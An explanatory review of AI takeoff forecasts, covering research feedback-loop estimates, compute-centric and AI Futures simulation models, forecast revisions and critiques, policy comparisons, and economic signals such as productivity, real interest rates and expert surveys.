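METR's report led several forecasters to expect a faster takeoff, but the pace can double without the acceleration being self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. In their September 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was about 60 percent as strong as it needed to be to sustain itself, because each point on the Epoch index was raising research productivity by about 9 percent rather than the required 15 percent.

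The two results are compatible, because a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still amplify progress from other sources. Suppose more chips and staff improve software by 1 percent, and each 1 percent improvement helps AI to find another half a percent. The total gain is then:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Even a loop with only half the strength it needs to sustain itself eventually makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and a loop with 60 percent makes it 2.5 times as fast. In both cases, progress would slow down if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

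A loop as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated should therefore produce a pace multiplier of roughly 2. That multiplier doesn't show that the loop is still below the threshold, because they also thought the loop was getting stronger. Research productivity doubles every five points at their threshold of 15 percent a point, and every eight points at 9 percent. The Slack polls suggest that labor uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, but employees' estimates are too unreliable to distinguish between the two rates.

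Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, including internal records of algorithmic efficiency and documents on AI's autonomous research. Publishing even rough figures would let other researchers estimate directly how strong the feedback loop is, without relying on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

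## Simulations that combine the pieces

The feedback loop in AI research depends on spending, chips, algorithms and the share of work that AI does. These all change together, so a simulation models them jointly. It starts from current values and moves forward in small steps, calculating how much computing power developers can buy, how capable the resulting AI is, how much research that AI can do, and how much faster algorithms then improve. It produces a date for each milestone and the time between them. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so modelers run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from ranges they find plausible. This is called Monte Carlo analysis.

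Simulations that combine the pieces show what a given set of beliefs about investment, chips and automation implies about takeoff, and which of those beliefs matter most. They add no evidence about the inputs.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The speed is how quickly developers increase the effective compute in their largest training runs, through higher spending, cheaper computation and better algorithms.

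Davidson began with a simple calculation and added complications one by one:

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| A gap of 10,000 times and growth of about 3.2 times a year | 8 |
| More realistic limits on what human investment can achieve | 12 |
| AI that speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Random draws, with a typical gap of about 2,000 times | 4 |
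| A chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

AI's help with research and growth therefore cuts the estimate by more than half. In the Monte Carlo analysis, 80 percent of the takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. At the growth rate in the table's first row, crossing a gap of 10 times would take two years, and crossing a gap of 100 million times would take 16. Davidson had only weak evidence from machine learning and biology for choosing between gap sizes.

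In the model, an early arrival of advanced AI also tends to go with a fast takeoff. If human-level AI is easy to build, it arrives sooner, and developers are already close to it when AI can do 20 percent of tasks. They could close much of the remaining gap just by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run.

Davidson's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years sooner than in an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that both had predicted spending and chip prices well but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which roughly tripled in efficiency each year instead of improving by 30 percent. Davidson's summary put the recent rate at roughly one doubling a year, which is above 30 percent but well short of a tripling. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein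 and colleagues estimate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years even without AI's help. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that newer data moved the median in Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### GATE

Davidson's model requires an assumption about how fast spending on AI will grow. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment within the simulation. More computing power and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power and research. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion, and ideas get harder to find as technology improves, as in Jones's equation. Users can change the assumptions on a website and compare the economic effects of different policies.

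GATE's dates depend heavily on the assumed amount of effective compute needed for full automation. Like Davidson, Epoch AI bases this assumption on comparisons with the human brain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by about a year, so a thousandfold error shifts the date by about three years. With median values for its inputs, GATE projects that AI will be able to do all cognitive work in 2034.

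Both models calculate world output, so users can apply Christiano's test to the results. They are less useful for the period after AI has taken over all AI research. Davidson did not study that period closely, but he guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year, mainly because AI at that stage would multiply research effort on algorithms more than tenfold.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its model for that period and the years just before it. The December 2025 version has three stages. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they reach the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. It adjusts the trend for slower future growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

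The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher and mainly concerns "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but the company soon lacks the computing power to run them all. Further acceleration requires AI that gets more out of each experiment.

The third stage covers the feedback once AI does all the research. Better research taste speeds up progress, while ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings and no help from extra chips or better coding, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows. But in 38 percent of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

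The arrival date depends most on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. The estimate of that rate is based on how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on other tasks, which may not resemble choosing experiments.

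The model also leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. With Lifland's settings, the median run took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. His own median was two years, largely because he adjusted for these omissions. This adjustment changed the answer more than many of the model's inputs could.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added the time needed to train a new system before its improvements can help research, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also added two alternatives to time horizons for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI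 speeds up software engineers.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, the date moves to November 2027. If the doubling time stays at five months but the starting uplift is only 1.2, the upper end of what METR's latest trial found, the date moves to May 2029.

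### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

*AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025, combines a story with numerical forecasts. It describes full automation of coding early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The group did not think this timeline was more likely than not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year but his median was 2028, and that others on the team expected slower progress. It suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Individual details were less likely still. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular kind of goals the scenario's AIs adopt.

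AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each author's median date for what the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates in the table are adjusted by the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
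|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later in 2025, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI. With median settings, the original time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December model gave December 2031. A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. About two of the five years came from reducing the modeled effect of AI's early help with research, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Counting computing power for experiments added about a year, and slower expected growth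 in chips and staff added about another. New estimates for other inputs added the last year.

The move back toward shorter timelines began in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised time horizons and strong results from new models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

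Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It judged that the scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-year.

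Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-center construction. The group itself estimated that AI's speedup of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One author replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Higher revenue is evidence that the products are useful, but the research speedup matters most for takeoff.

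### The November 2026 forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's report on Anthropic as showing that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. The new estimate put the speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after it had lagged far behind earlier in the year. Such a reversal could mean that AI's contribution grew very quickly, or that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

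The group then used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
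| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For the Epoch index, the later date relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, while the earlier one assumes that AI contributed almost nothing a year before. Several of the simple methods leave out further speedup from automation, so their dates are too late if the feedback loop gets stronger. But employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

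The method that keeps only matching runs does account for further automation. It gives the earliest date partly because AI in those runs already has the research taste of a typical human researcher. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is rapid, but the speedup was rising even faster in the typical run that matched only the November figure.

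Discarding runs that contradict new evidence makes sense if the model is basically right. But more than 96 percent of Kokotajlo's runs had a smaller speedup, so the forecast comes from combinations of inputs that he had previously thought unlikely. Such an unexpected result is also a reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both its inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

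The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's data. The low end of METR's range is 1.3 times the old pace. Attributing 80 percent of that increase to AI gives a speedup of only 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 the group used for May.

All six authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. They give lower odds, between 35 and 65 percent, to Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028. That milestone also covers tasks far from AI research, for which the group's model is only a rough guide.

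TheZvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks the shift toward earlier dates is right, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He also argues that a large part of the shift should have come months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster internal progress.

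### Do the chosen inputs decide the answer?

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects that the scenario's authors presented it as the product of rigorous modeling. One problem with the original forecasts is how much depended on the choice of curve. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person eight hours, and that time horizons next double in four months. The table shows how long they would take to reach two possible requirements for an Automated Coder, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

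| Required time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 32 months | 23 months |
| 100 working years | 58 months | 31 months |

On the accelerating curve, making the requirement a hundred times longer adds less than nine months, and any finite requirement is met within 40 months. Assuming acceleration therefore guarantees an early date almost regardless of what AI has to achieve. A few years of data can't establish whether each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the same time or more.

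The authors accepted some of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent their model's typical path, and they dropped one of their arguments for an accelerating curve. They defended using estimates where data are lacking, arguing that a forecast needs some value for every important input and that publishing the model lets critics substitute their own. Lifland had also allowed for errors in the original model by setting his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028.

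The August revision reduced the dependence on time horizons. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, though he had chosen the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group's members may have been subconsciously biased toward values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose values before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

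Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same public evidence in August, yet their medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070. The gap between their forecasts indicates the uncertainty better than either person's range. When a reader pointed out that the forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

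In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead criticizes the data, comparing the forecasts with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At both companies, AI completes much shorter tasks than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 percent reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks that favor tidy tasks a computer can grade.

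These records count strongly against forecasts that treat METR's time horizons as a direct measure of real work. They count less against the November forecast, which relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic, a company that has not published comparable records. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. Still, if similar records from Anthropic showed slow growth in the length of real research tasks, they would weaken the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

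Other skeptics expect progress to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that these skeptics should say when the curve will flatten and why. For anyone without a model of the causes, it recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under one version of the rule, the chance that a trend that has lasted *T* years will end within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). A seven-year-old trend would have a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years.

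This is a fair answer to someone who assumes that progress is about to stop, but it supports only a continuation of the existing trend. A fast takeoff requires further acceleration, and forecasters need evidence about the feedback loop itself to predict that. Kokotajlo acknowledged in December 2025 that he trusted the model less for the speed of takeoff than for the arrival date, because researchers understand so little about what happens once AI automates its own development.

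### Comparing policies

Simulations can also compare policies by running the same assumed future with and without a change. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

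The estimate is so small because staff and existing AI systems could keep improving algorithms during the delay, so the training run would start later but with better methods. Lifland found larger effects from making a company wait before it uses each new model to improve AI, because this lengthens every round of the feedback loop instead of just one. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

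These figures are medians of wide distributions, but the ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the model's dates, because many input errors would affect every policy similarly. The comparison could still be wrong if progress depends more or less on large new training runs than it does in the model. If AI research needed the next big AI model before it could go much faster, delaying that AI model by six weeks could delay progress by nearly six weeks.

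## Economic statistics, asset prices and expert forecasts

Simulations of takeoff rely heavily on data from inside AI companies. If AI is about to transform the economy, signs may also appear in official statistics, the interest rates investors accept, and the forecasts of economists and AI researchers. None of these clearly points to explosive growth, but each could fail to show it for a different reason.

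### Output and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The government's first estimate was 3.4 percent, and growth in the second quarter was 2.2 percent. Quarterly figures swing this much in ordinary times, so a single strong quarter is weak evidence of any effect from AI.

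Productivity (output per hour worked) is more informative. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. That is slightly below the 2.3 percent for 2025 and well below the 3.2 percent for 2024 in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The later revision to output will probably add two or three tenths of a point, but even then productivity would not be accelerating. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, though part of that improvement came before ChatGPT existed.

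So far, AI's most visible contribution to growth has come from investment in building it. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Barron's calculated that computers, communications equipment, data centers, software and research together accounted for 37 percent of American growth in the first nine months of 2025, as 余 reports in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*. That share includes some software and research unrelated to AI.

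Such figures also overstate the boost to American output, because many of the chips are imported. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion but gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only $4 billion. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that AI construction competes with other projects for workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025.

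The gains from using AI are much harder to see, because the national accounts don't record them separately. They should appear in productivity, but productivity growth normally varies by more than the effects economists are arguing about. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is consistent with both Acemoglu's estimate that AI adds less than 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

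GDP can also miss real gains. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a contract instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured spending falls by $300 even though the person still has a contract. Statisticians value the research a company does for its own use by its cost, so if AI let a laboratory do twice as much research with the same budget, GDP would not change until the results led to higher sales. This matters for takeoff because forecasters expect the first large effects in AI research.

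Real growth also depends on price indexes. If spending on software rises by 10 percent and statisticians think prices stayed the same, they record 10 percent more software. If they think prices fell by 5 percent, they record about 16 percent more. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the November revision to GDP came largely from new data on software prices.

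### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics. His reasoning starts from the elasticity of substitution. If computers can easily replace workers, firms should buy more computers as they get cheaper, so a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. If consumers can easily switch to information products, those products should take up a growing share of spending, and the whole economy should start to grow as fast as its fastest-growing part. If substitution is difficult, the slow-growing parts hold back overall growth, as in Baumol's cost disease.

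Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning, and two came out positive. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but slowly, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The table compares five of his tests with recent American figures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Latest figures | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 3.2 percent in 2024, 2.3 in 2025, 2.1 over the latest year | No |
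| Capital's share of income rises | Labor's share fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Investment in it is growing about three times as fast as business investment overall | Probably |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent after falling for decades | No |
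| Wage growth accelerates | Real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent over the latest year | No |

The same two tests are positive now as in 2021, though investment in information technology has become much stronger. Labor's share had been falling for decades before generative AI, so its new low is weak evidence of a change. The rise in computer prices is ambiguous. It shows that chip supply is a bottleneck, but a takeoff could begin this way if AI raised the value of each chip faster than factories could make more.

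The tests are better at detecting a gradual transformation of the whole economy than a sudden one that starts inside AI companies, because AI may remain a tiny share of output until shortly before it dominates.

### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

Asset prices could give an earlier warning because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation. Stock prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, while a risk of extinction lowers the value of those profits.

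The argument is that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Suppose someone will consume $100,000 worth of goods this year and $130,000 next year, and values each additional dollar in inverse proportion to how much they already consume. A dollar next year is then worth only 100/130, or 77 cents, to them. If they also discount the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience, they will lend a dollar only in return for about $1.31. The general formula is:

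*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Expecting extinction also raises the interest rate, because people have little reason to save for years they don't expect to live to see.

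Long-term rates respond much less if investors consider explosive growth possible but unlikely. In the next table, growth either stays normal for 30 years or jumps to 30 percent after ten years. If it jumps, lenders end up almost 200 times richer and hardly value a fixed repayment, so the price of a 30-year bond depends almost entirely on the chance of normal growth.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in ten years | 30-year real rate if the normal rate is 2 percent | If the normal rate is 3 percent |
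|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 2.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 30 percent | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 50 percent | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 90 percent | 9.9 | 11.0 |

Thirty-year American inflation-protected bonds yielded 3.19 percent and ten-year ones yielded 2.78 percent on November 23, 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year yield had risen by about a percentage point in a year. The 30-year yield was −0.6 percent at the end of 2021, according to Richter's *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (2026).

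If the normal rate is 2 percent, a yield of 3.19 percent implies that investors see a roughly 30 percent chance of explosive growth. If the normal rate is 3 percent, the same yield implies a chance of only about 5 percent. Nobody can observe the normal rate, so we can't tell from the yield alone which chance investors see. The yield does show that investors as a group aren't confident that explosive growth with widely shared gains will come soon. Even a higher yield wouldn't be proof that it was coming. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41 percent in January 2000, near the peak of the internet boom, and explosive growth didn't follow.

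The recent rise in yields has several other causes. Richter attributes part of it to the Federal Reserve ending the bond purchases that had pushed yields down. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* points to large government deficits and to borrowing by companies building AI. Corporate bond sales from January to August 2026 were 27 percent higher than a year earlier. A Reuters columnist instead thinks bond markets may be starting to price in AI's long-term effect on productivity as well as the investment boom. These explanations are hard to separate because borrowing to build a data center pushes up interest rates whether or not the data center ever speeds up growth.

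### What if investors are inattentive, or won't share in the gains?

Chow and colleagues first argued in January 2023 that low real rates meant either that advanced AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. Markets can be wrong for a long time about an event with no precedent, because investors who bet on it may lose money for years before they are proved right. A bet on higher real rates in early 2023 would have made money by now, but this doesn't show that markets were underestimating AI, because an investor who was only worried about government debt could have made the same bet.

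Event studies avoid some of these problems by measuring how prices change when news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth for everyone.

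In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If these effects added up, 30 releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when growth is normally around 2 percent. Alternatively, in that model, each release could have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points, but it would be odd for investors to conclude that from better AI. The simplest model is therefore probably missing something.

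PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* finds the same pattern in a forward rate, the interest rate investors expect for a five-year period that starts in five years. The real forward rate rose by about one percentage point from January 2023, but it fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days with major model releases. It must therefore have risen by about two points over the other days combined. PIMCO suggests that the rate fell on release days because people save more when they fear losing their jobs, and because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

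Uncertainty can cancel the effect of faster expected growth on interest rates, even without job losses. In Chow and colleagues' formula with *σ* = 1, expected growth of 5 percent adds 5 percentage points to the interest rate, and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around that growth rate subtracts 4.5.

Investors may also expect gains that they cannot share in. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most work. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, because most people do not get richer as fast as the economy grows and so lack the usual reason to save less. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that people's share of future AI labor depends on how wealthy they are when it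 arrives. They therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of AI on interest rates depends on who is expected to gain. Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Dan Björkegren in which yields fell around releases of models whose weights companies keep private and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. The two kinds of model also differ in other ways, such as capability, so this is only suggestive. Still, low or falling interest rates are much better evidence against a boom with widely shared gains than against one with concentrated gains.

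### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question about takeoff described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

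The researchers' median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2047. Similar surveys had given 2061 in 2016 and about 2059 in 2022. The forecast therefore moved about two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then more than a decade earlier in the following year, after ChatGPT appeared. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116, almost 70 years later, although an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks. These answers are useful as evidence that researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they vary too much to be useful for predicting when one would happen.

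### What the panels expect for growth

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most detailed survey on AI and growth, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

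Economists and superforecasters forecast American growth overall and under "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent probability and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

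| Group | Median annual growth in 2045–2049, overall | With rapid AI progress | Typical 10th to 90th percentile with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| General public | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The typical AI expert's 90th-percentile forecast, even assuming rapid AI progress, is far below the 19 percent annual growth needed to double output in four years. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, but Karger and colleagues counted everything above 10 percent as 10 percent when they combined the distributions, so a strong boom and explosive growth look the same in their summary.

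The question about rapid progress is more informative than the overall forecast. A median forecast can stay at 2.5 percent even if forecasters see a 14 percent chance of 30 percent growth, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the unlikely cases are. Karger and colleagues asked separately about rapid progress and found that most economists don't expect explosive growth even if AI becomes that capable.

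There are two reasons to discount these figures. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results to match the experience and location of those invited, but people who agree to spend eight hours forecasting may differ in other ways. The survey also closed in February 2026, before AI's advances in mathematics that October and before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

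Multiple-choice surveys can give quite different results. In a 2023 survey of European economists described by Chow and colleagues, 64 percent answered that AI would raise global growth to between 4 and 6 percent over the next decade. Many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase, so the answer options probably inflated the result.

### Forecasting platforms

Forecasts on a website such as Metaculus can change daily, whereas surveys take months. Metaculus has a question about how long it would take to get from a weak form of general AI to superintelligence, which is close to how the AI Futures Project measures takeoff. But forecasts on such questions are sensitive to definitions. Andrews and Farboodi found that some model releases led forecasters to expect general AI later under one definition, while forecasts on another question about human-level AI before 2040 became more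 optimistic on average around the same releases.

Forecasters also have weak incentives to be accurate about the distant future. Someone who forecasts next month's events quickly learns whether they were right and can build a reputation. A forecast about 2045 brings neither benefit for two decades, and a forecaster who expects extinction or vast wealth has little reason to care how it is eventually scored.

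### Track records

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the probabilities of future events, including several in AI. Four of the AI events have since happened, three of them scores on AI benchmarks and one a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these four a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts on AI and related subjects 24.6 percent. The two groups gave Olympiad gold in 2025 probabilities of 2.3 and 8.6 percent, so the experts were about as skeptical as Christiano, and both groups were more skeptical than Yudkowsky.

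Both groups clearly underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. This is a good reason to expect similar groups to underestimate future AI capabilities. The evidence is weaker than four independent errors would be, because all four results came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The forecasts were also about capabilities, and someone who underestimates test scores can still be right that hospitals will take decades to change. People who expect fast progress have made the opposite mistake, as when *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025.

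Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within about a year, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting AI takeoff. Predicting from similar past cases (the outside view) usually works well on short-term geopolitical questions, but it becomes less reliable once AI begins to do AI research.

Forecasting skill is also hard to measure when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives explosive growth a 1 percent chance of starting each year and another gives it 10 percent. The first forecast implies a 90 percent chance of ten years without explosive growth and the second implies 35 percent, so ten such years would favor the first forecaster by only 2.6 to one. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate on short-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about long-term existential risk, so their accuracy gives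 little help in choosing between those views.

### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

Karger and colleagues found that doubts about rapid AI progress mostly do not explain why economists forecast low growth. The economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came more from differing views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views about when it would arrive. Disagreement within each group was also larger than the gap between the groups.

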